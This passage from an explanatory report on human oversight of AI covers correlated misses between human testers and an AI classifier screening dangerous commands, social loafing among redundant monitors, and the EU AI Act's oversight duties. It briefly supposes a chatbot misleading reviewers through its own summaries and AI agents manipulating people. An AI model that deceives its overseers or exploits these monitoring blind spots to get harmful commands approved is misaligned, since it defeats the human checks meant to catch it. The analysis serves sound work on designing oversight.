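In Anthropic's results, the human testers and the AI classifier also tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they refused only 6. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The misses probably overlapped because some commands were harder than others to recognise as dangerous.

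Reviewers are less likely to miss the same cases if they have different skills or see different evidence. Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing oversight this way. An operator might watch single outputs, a domain expert might review borderline cases, and developers might look for patterns over time. For a shopping chatbot, one person could read whole conversations while another compared the chatbot's descriptions of the same product with and without sponsorship. But if both relied on the chatbot's own summary, that summary could mislead them in the same way.

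### When people know that others are checking

People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor an automated process alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the automation less often. Even when she combined the two partners' results, the pairs were no safer than a person working alone.

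Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) found a similar effect when the partner was a machine. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, 42 people inspected images of circuit boards for faults. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already checked. The robot was reliable until near the end, when it missed five faults. People working with it found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The two groups examined about as much of each board and took about as long, so a supervisor measuring only time spent would not have noticed the difference. The people with a robot partner seem to have looked without paying full attention.

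If approvers lost the same proportion of their detections, each would catch about 10.7% of dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, and three together would catch about 29% instead of 35%. Three would still be better than one, but the advantage could become very small if they also shared blind spots. The loss may be larger for people who check after an AI classifier that is nearly always right, because they have good reason to relax.

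An organisation can limit this by having reviewers decide before they see anyone else's verdict, and by recording each person's decisions separately. Planted test items would then show whether reviewers do worse when they know that a colleague or a classifier is also checking. Sending only some cases to a second person, without saying which, might also keep reviewers from putting in less effort, but the other cases would still get no second check.

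### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An ordinary shopping chatbot or coding agent is usually not in this category. The Act splits the duties between the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

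Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

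The Act also requires a second reviewer when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd. The deployer normally can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers it disproportionate. Requiring both people to agree mainly protects against false matches, but it also makes them more likely to reject a true one. For the same reason, requiring both reviewers to object before anyone could stop an AI agent would be the wrong rule for catching manipulation.

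These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

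The Act sets no minimum hit rate, entrance test or number of training hours, so "competence" could mean completing a morning's course or demonstrating an ability to catch planted errors. Gaube and colleagues note that the legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. The evidence on selection favours measuring competence on realistic cases, both manipulative and harmless, from the system the person will oversee. A certificate in spotting deception, or years of using AI, would be much weaker evidence of competence.
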